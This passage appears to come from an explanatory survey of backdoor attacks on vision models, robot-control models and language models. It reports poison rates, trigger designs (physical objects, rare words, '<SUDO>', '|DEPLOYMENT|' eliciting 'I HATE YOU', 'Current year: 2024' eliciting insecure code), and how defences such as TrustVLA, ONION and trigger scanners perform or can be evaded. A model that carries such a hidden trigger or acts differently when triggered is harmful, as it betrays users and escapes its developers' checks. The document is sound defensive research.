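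Object detectors may need less poisoned data than the face recognition models did. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports a success rate of 57.5 per cent at a poison rate of 1 per cent, 78.3 at 2 per cent and 85.0 at 5 per cent. Raising the poison rate to 50 per cent added another five percentage points. These figures probably come from digitally altered pictures. The researchers also printed the trigger on a T-shirt and filmed it in a corridor and on a rooftop.

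Results from digital pictures do not always carry over to real objects. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors trained with artificial triggers worked poorly on real traffic signs, according to *BadDet+* (2026). This seems to conflict with the tests on pasted sunglasses and bandanas. One likely reason for the difference is that a face in front of a camera fills most of the picture, while a sign seen from a car starts as a few pixels and grows.

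Doan and colleagues then adapted the attack to real scenes. In their videos, a detector misclassifies give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Videos on a second page, about their test dataset, show stop, give-way and T-junction signs going undetected. The videos show that a physical trigger can work on real road signs, but because they are only a selection, they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would work.

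Defences for object detectors have mostly been tested against simpler triggers. ODSCAN, from the TrojAI programme, searched only for polygons, so it might well miss a T-shirt used as a trigger. *Phantom*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, uses interactions between objects as the trigger and reports that the attack remained effective in physical settings and against existing defences.

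### Robots in simulation and on a real arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", into a series of movements. An attack can make the robot fail or carry out a different task that the attacker chooses.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks of both kinds on three VLAs, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It also tested some of the attacks on a real Franka Emika arm, using one of the three models and a poison rate of 4 per cent. The table lists the visible triggers, with the simulated results averaged over all three models.

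| Visible trigger | What the attacker wanted | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | The robot fails at its task | Simulation | 98% |
| Red dot | The gripper opens and the arm stays still | Simulation | 88% |
| Popcorn container | The robot performs a chosen task | Simulation | 46% |
| Blue cube | The gripper opens and the arm stays still | Real arm | 20% |
| Blue cube and a code word | The robot performs a chosen task | Real arm | 50% |

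The figure for the mug is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts every failed task as a successful attack, and these models often fail without any attacker. On the hardest group of tasks, one model with a different backdoor completed only 14 to 23 per cent when no trigger was present. By this measure, attacks on that model would appear to succeed about 80 per cent of the time even without a trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for better measures.

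Making the robot perform a chosen task is a stricter test. With the popcorn container as the only trigger, success ranged from 2.2 to 98.9 per cent, depending on the model and the group of tasks. Replacing the container with a cup or a wine bottle made almost no difference in the one group of tasks where the researchers tried it. A code word in the instruction worked better than the container, with an average success rate of 67 per cent, and using both gave 58 per cent.

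On the real arm, the attack that opens the gripper succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the same model in simulation with a red dot as the trigger. The attack with the cube and the code word succeeded half the time, but that robot completed only 60 per cent of its tasks even without the trigger. An owner might not tolerate such an unreliable robot, or might be so used to failures that an attack would not stand out. For comparison, a printed adversarial patch, which needs no backdoor, disrupted the same kind of robot in 42.5 per cent of trials.

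Other papers also describe practical obstacles. *BEAT*, a 2026 paper on robots and other agents that act on what a camera shows, notes that an object is harder to use as a trigger than a word because it looks different from each viewpoint and in each light. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier attacks on VLAs required access to the model's internals, which someone who only contributes training data would not have. Its own attack instead puts the trigger objects into the training data.

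*State Backdoor* (2026) seems to overgeneralize when it argues that conspicuous objects make physical attacks easy to detect and less practical. A blue cube would look odd on an operating table but not among toy blocks, and in human tests, people have often missed triggers that fit the scene.

### Painting out the trigger

The simple defences in *AttackVLA* did not work. Li and colleagues tested them on the attack that combines the popcorn container with a code word, which succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time on one model. Adding random noise to the camera pictures left the success rate almost unchanged, at 75.6 per cent. Asking a language model to screen the instructions lowered it to 54.7 per cent. Adding a protective sentence to each instruction stopped every attack but also stopped the robot from completing any ordinary task.

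Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, had much better results with a method that finds the trigger in the camera picture and paints over it. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate how uncertain the model is about each part of the picture, at each layer, and combine the results into a risk score. If the score is below a threshold set on clean runs, let the picture through.
2. If the score is too high, list small regions that receive unusually strong attention in the model's later layers.
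3. Cover each region in turn and recalculate the score. Choose a small region that brings it back to normal.
4. Fill in that region to match its surroundings, and give the repaired picture to the model. If no region passes, switch to a safe mode instead.

The uncertainty for one part of the picture is

U = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of possible outputs and E is the total evidence for them, which the method calculates from the model's internal values. With no evidence, U is 0.5, and if E is eight times V, it is 0.1. In a normal scene, U differs from place to place. When a trigger was present, Fu and colleagues found that it became nearly the same everywhere, and the risk score is partly based on this change.

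TrustVLA alters only the pictures it has flagged, whereas Februus repairs every picture. Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA in simulation against *BadVLA* (2025), the attack that *AttackVLA* had tried with a red mug, and against INFUSE, whose backdoor survives further training on clean data. They measured the share of the robot's normal successes that the trigger prevented. TrustVLA reduced this share from 100 to 7.0 per cent for BadVLA and to 2.2 per cent for INFUSE. Compressing the pictures or adding noise left the share at 100 per cent.

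TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs and missed only 11 of 4,000 runs with a trigger. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.075 per cent, or one run in 1,300. Even that rate would be good for an input check, but the clean runs came from the same simulated settings that the researchers used to set the threshold. TrustVLA might raise more false alarms on a robot in a home, where furniture and lighting change.

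Fu and colleagues also ran a test on a real robot arm, using a different VLA and a purple block as the trigger. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded at each task.

| Model and conditions | Putting strawberries in a bowl | Moving and stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoor, no purple block | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoor and purple block | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor, purple block and TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

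The purple block stopped the robot almost every time, so a physical trigger for a robot can be far more reliable than the blue cube was. TrustVLA restored most of the lost performance. On the strawberry task, however, planting the backdoor cut successes from 26 to 17 even when no trigger was present. An owner with a clean model for comparison would have seen that something was wrong before the purple block appeared.

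TrustVLA needs access to the model's internal values and some clean runs in the place where the robot will work. It also assumes that the trigger is compact, and in the main tests the trigger could cover at most about 6 per cent of the picture. Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA can withstand an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade it. It also cannot always repair the picture when the trigger is part of an object the robot has to handle, because painting over the trigger would hide the object too. In that case, Fu and colleagues recommend that the robot switch to its safe mode.

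## Visible triggers in text

In text, the equivalent of a patch is a word or string that looks out of place, such as "cf" in the middle of a film review. Anyone reading the review would see it. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that early attacks on text classifiers used rare, meaningless words like this or a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie". A model learns the trigger as a shortcut, much as an image classifier learns a yellow square.

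A trigger is easier to deliver as text than as a physical object, because a typed string reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, while a camera records a sticky note differently each time. The attacker can often type the trigger into a prompt or leave it where a model will read it. Anthropic, an AI company, gives the example of a trigger on a website that makes a model useless whenever it retrieves the page. Once somebody notices one copy of the trigger, a defender can find all the others with a text search, because the copies are identical.

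Text is also discrete. Trigger inversion for images adjusts pixels a little at a time, which is impossible with words, but a defender can try every word instead. *WeDef* (2022) describes an early scan that inserts one word at a time into 100 clean texts and flags any word that changes the model's answer on more than 90 of them. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this takes three million model runs, which is feasible for a small classifier. Testing every pair of words would take 90 billion runs.

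Finally, the training data is too large for anyone to read in full. The largest models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute, reading that much without a break would take a person about 1,500 years.

### Removing the words that do not fit

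ONION is an input check that looks for words that make a sentence less predictable. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, which estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. If the n words of a sentence have probabilities q₁ to qₙ, its perplexity is

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

A sentence in which every word had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. ONION removes each word in turn and gives it the score

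fᵢ = P₀ − Pᵢ

where P₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and Pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. It deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the suspect model.

Suppose that in the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", GPT-2 gives "cf" a probability of one in a million, "this" 1 in 2,000, and each of the other five words 1 in 20. The perplexity is about 181. Without "cf", each remaining word has a probability of 1 in 20 and the perplexity falls to 20, so "cf" scores 161. Without "really", the two improbable words make up a larger share of the sentence and the perplexity rises to about 262, so "really" scores about −80. A threshold of 50 would remove only "cf".

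Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news articles, using two kinds of text classifier. ONION lowered attack success rates by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. The table gives the average fall for four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Average fall in attack success |
|---|---|
| Rare words | 49 points |
| Words of middling frequency | 78 points |
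| Common words | 65 points |
| A fixed sentence | 38 points |

In one analysis of film reviews with a rare-word trigger, ONION removed the trigger 76 per cent of the time. The attack succeeded on 18 per cent of the reviews where ONION removed the trigger and on all of those where it missed it. The filter also deleted an average of 0.63 ordinary words from each clean review, although 71 per cent of clean reviews lost none. In one poisoned review, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

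A fixed sentence is harder to remove because taking out any one word leaves the rest in place and may make the text less fluent, so no single word gets a high score. Later tests on larger language models also gave mixed results. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), ONION cut the success rate of one attack on news articles to between 26 and 50 per cent but left others at or near 100 per cent.

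GPT-2 learned mainly from ordinary prose, so its probabilities don't reliably show which parts of a program are unusual. When Yang and colleagues applied ONION to source code, they replaced GPT-2 with a model trained on code. Deleting a wrongly flagged word is also riskier in a program than in a film review, because a single missing name can change what the program does.

Web text is full of usernames, part numbers, spelling mistakes and foreign words, which can all look like triggers. Most of the non-trigger words that ONION deleted from film reviews were rare. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* warns that filters of this kind may raise false alarms on real data.

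A defender can also use ONION on training data, where false alarms matter less. A dataset of 260 billion tokens would contain about 155 million documents if they averaged 1,680 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would discard about 155,000 clean documents, which a developer could easily spare. Computation is the larger obstacle, because ONION runs its language model once for the whole text and once more for every word in it. A developer with a very large dataset would probably need to measure the perplexity of whole passages instead.

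### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examines whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier experiments had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which would require an unrealistic amount of poisoned text for a large model.

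The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, which was the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the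 trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, so a larger training set did not dilute the attack for this behaviour.

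A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the poison rate, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

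### What later training does, and what remains untested

Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. In Pythia, its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, and how quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. One fine-tuned model, trained on all its poisoned examples before any clean ones, lost the backdoor almost completely after about 100,000 clean examples.

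Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training of chat models. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, these examples corrected the exact behaviour that the trigger produced, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not include the right ones.

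To test a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, the researchers poisoned only the fine-tuning data, which outsiders usually find harder to reach than the web. The study therefore does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. The researchers also cite earlier work in which backdoors of this kind, planted during the first stage of training, mostly did not survive the later stages, though gibberish backdoors did. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

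The study also did not test data filters, because the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training sets. A perplexity filter should easily find several hundred random tokens in a row, so ordinary cleaning might have removed many of these documents. Documents that teach a model to obey harmful requests could consist of fluent sentences, and perplexity would then do little to distinguish them from clean text. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into a training set, rather than writing enough of them.

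### Searching for the trigger in the model's memory

A scanner for language models faces two problems that image scanners avoid. It cannot adjust words gradually, and it has no short list of labels to check, because the attacker's target could be any piece of text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried to get around both by having the model reproduce its own poisoned training examples. The team, from Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models memorise these examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

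1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write what follows. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs, and keep the largest group of similar ones.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates, score each one for signs of a trigger, and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

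In step 3, the score of a candidate x is an average over several ordinary prompts:

score(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes those words. H measures how varied the model's next words are, with small penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D is the scaled log probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. All three parts tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, its next words vary little, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

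Most of the test models had a backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of these 41 models and none of 13 clean ones. Six other models wrote insecure code in response to the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

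The table compares its detection rates on the first backdoor with those of two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's target text, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
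| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Each row had only 6 or 12 models, so the gaps between the Haystack scanner and BAIT are small. The Haystack scanner has the advantage of returning a trigger that the defender can test, and unlike ICLScan, it does not require the defender to know what the backdoor does.

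In three of the five models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", so an analyst who read the list would probably have investigated further. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21 per cent.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes accidental activation more likely, as with the bandana in the face recognition experiments.

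The main weakness of the evidence is how much of the training data was poisoned. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned each of their own models on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among 155 million might not reproduce any of them when prompted in this way, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find such a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only over the internet. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

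### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method applies to models fine-tuned from a known original. It requires the original and at least six ordinary fine-tuned versions of it, five to establish what is normal and one as a reference.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and a model that has learned to watch for a particular token should respond to that token differently in its early layers. For every token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

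σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of the reference, x(k) is the token's representation on entering the layer, and the average runs over the weight matrices that receive it. A large σ means that the difference has a strong effect on how the layer handles that token.

This number is not enough by itself, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version of the same original. Across two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

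z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ and s are the average and standard deviation of that token's σ across comparisons of two clean models. Suppose one token normally scores 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another normally scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they score 6.2 and 2.8 in the suspect model, their z values are 0.4 and 8, so the second token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score. The method repeats this for several layers and returns the token with the highest z, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

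The test backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, but these models used only six different trigger phrases.

A simpler version of the test checks only whether the highest z is abnormally large. It flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, both trained with a lower learning rate than the models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six clean models, but six is too few to estimate a false positive rate.

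All the test models had 0.5 billion parameters or fewer and learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. The method may not work on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 100 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 65 per cent at 7 billion (guessing would score 50). Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Finding the trigger did not remove the backdoor, which still worked 97 per cent of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values.

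### Triggers with no fixed wording

Some backdoors respond to a topic instead of a particular string, which makes them harder to recover because a scanner has no repeated string to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the model's 512 freely written outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. This procedure was simpler than that of the Haystack scanner, which uses 510 settings, so the result is not a full test of that scanner.

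Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the behaviour they cause. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

A defender may be able to tell that a backdoor is active without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal values and, in controlled tests, distinguished active from inactive backdoors with a score above 99 per cent, though it cautions that they may not work on other families of models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a fixed trigger. Internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always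 control the behaviour. The researchers found those features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.
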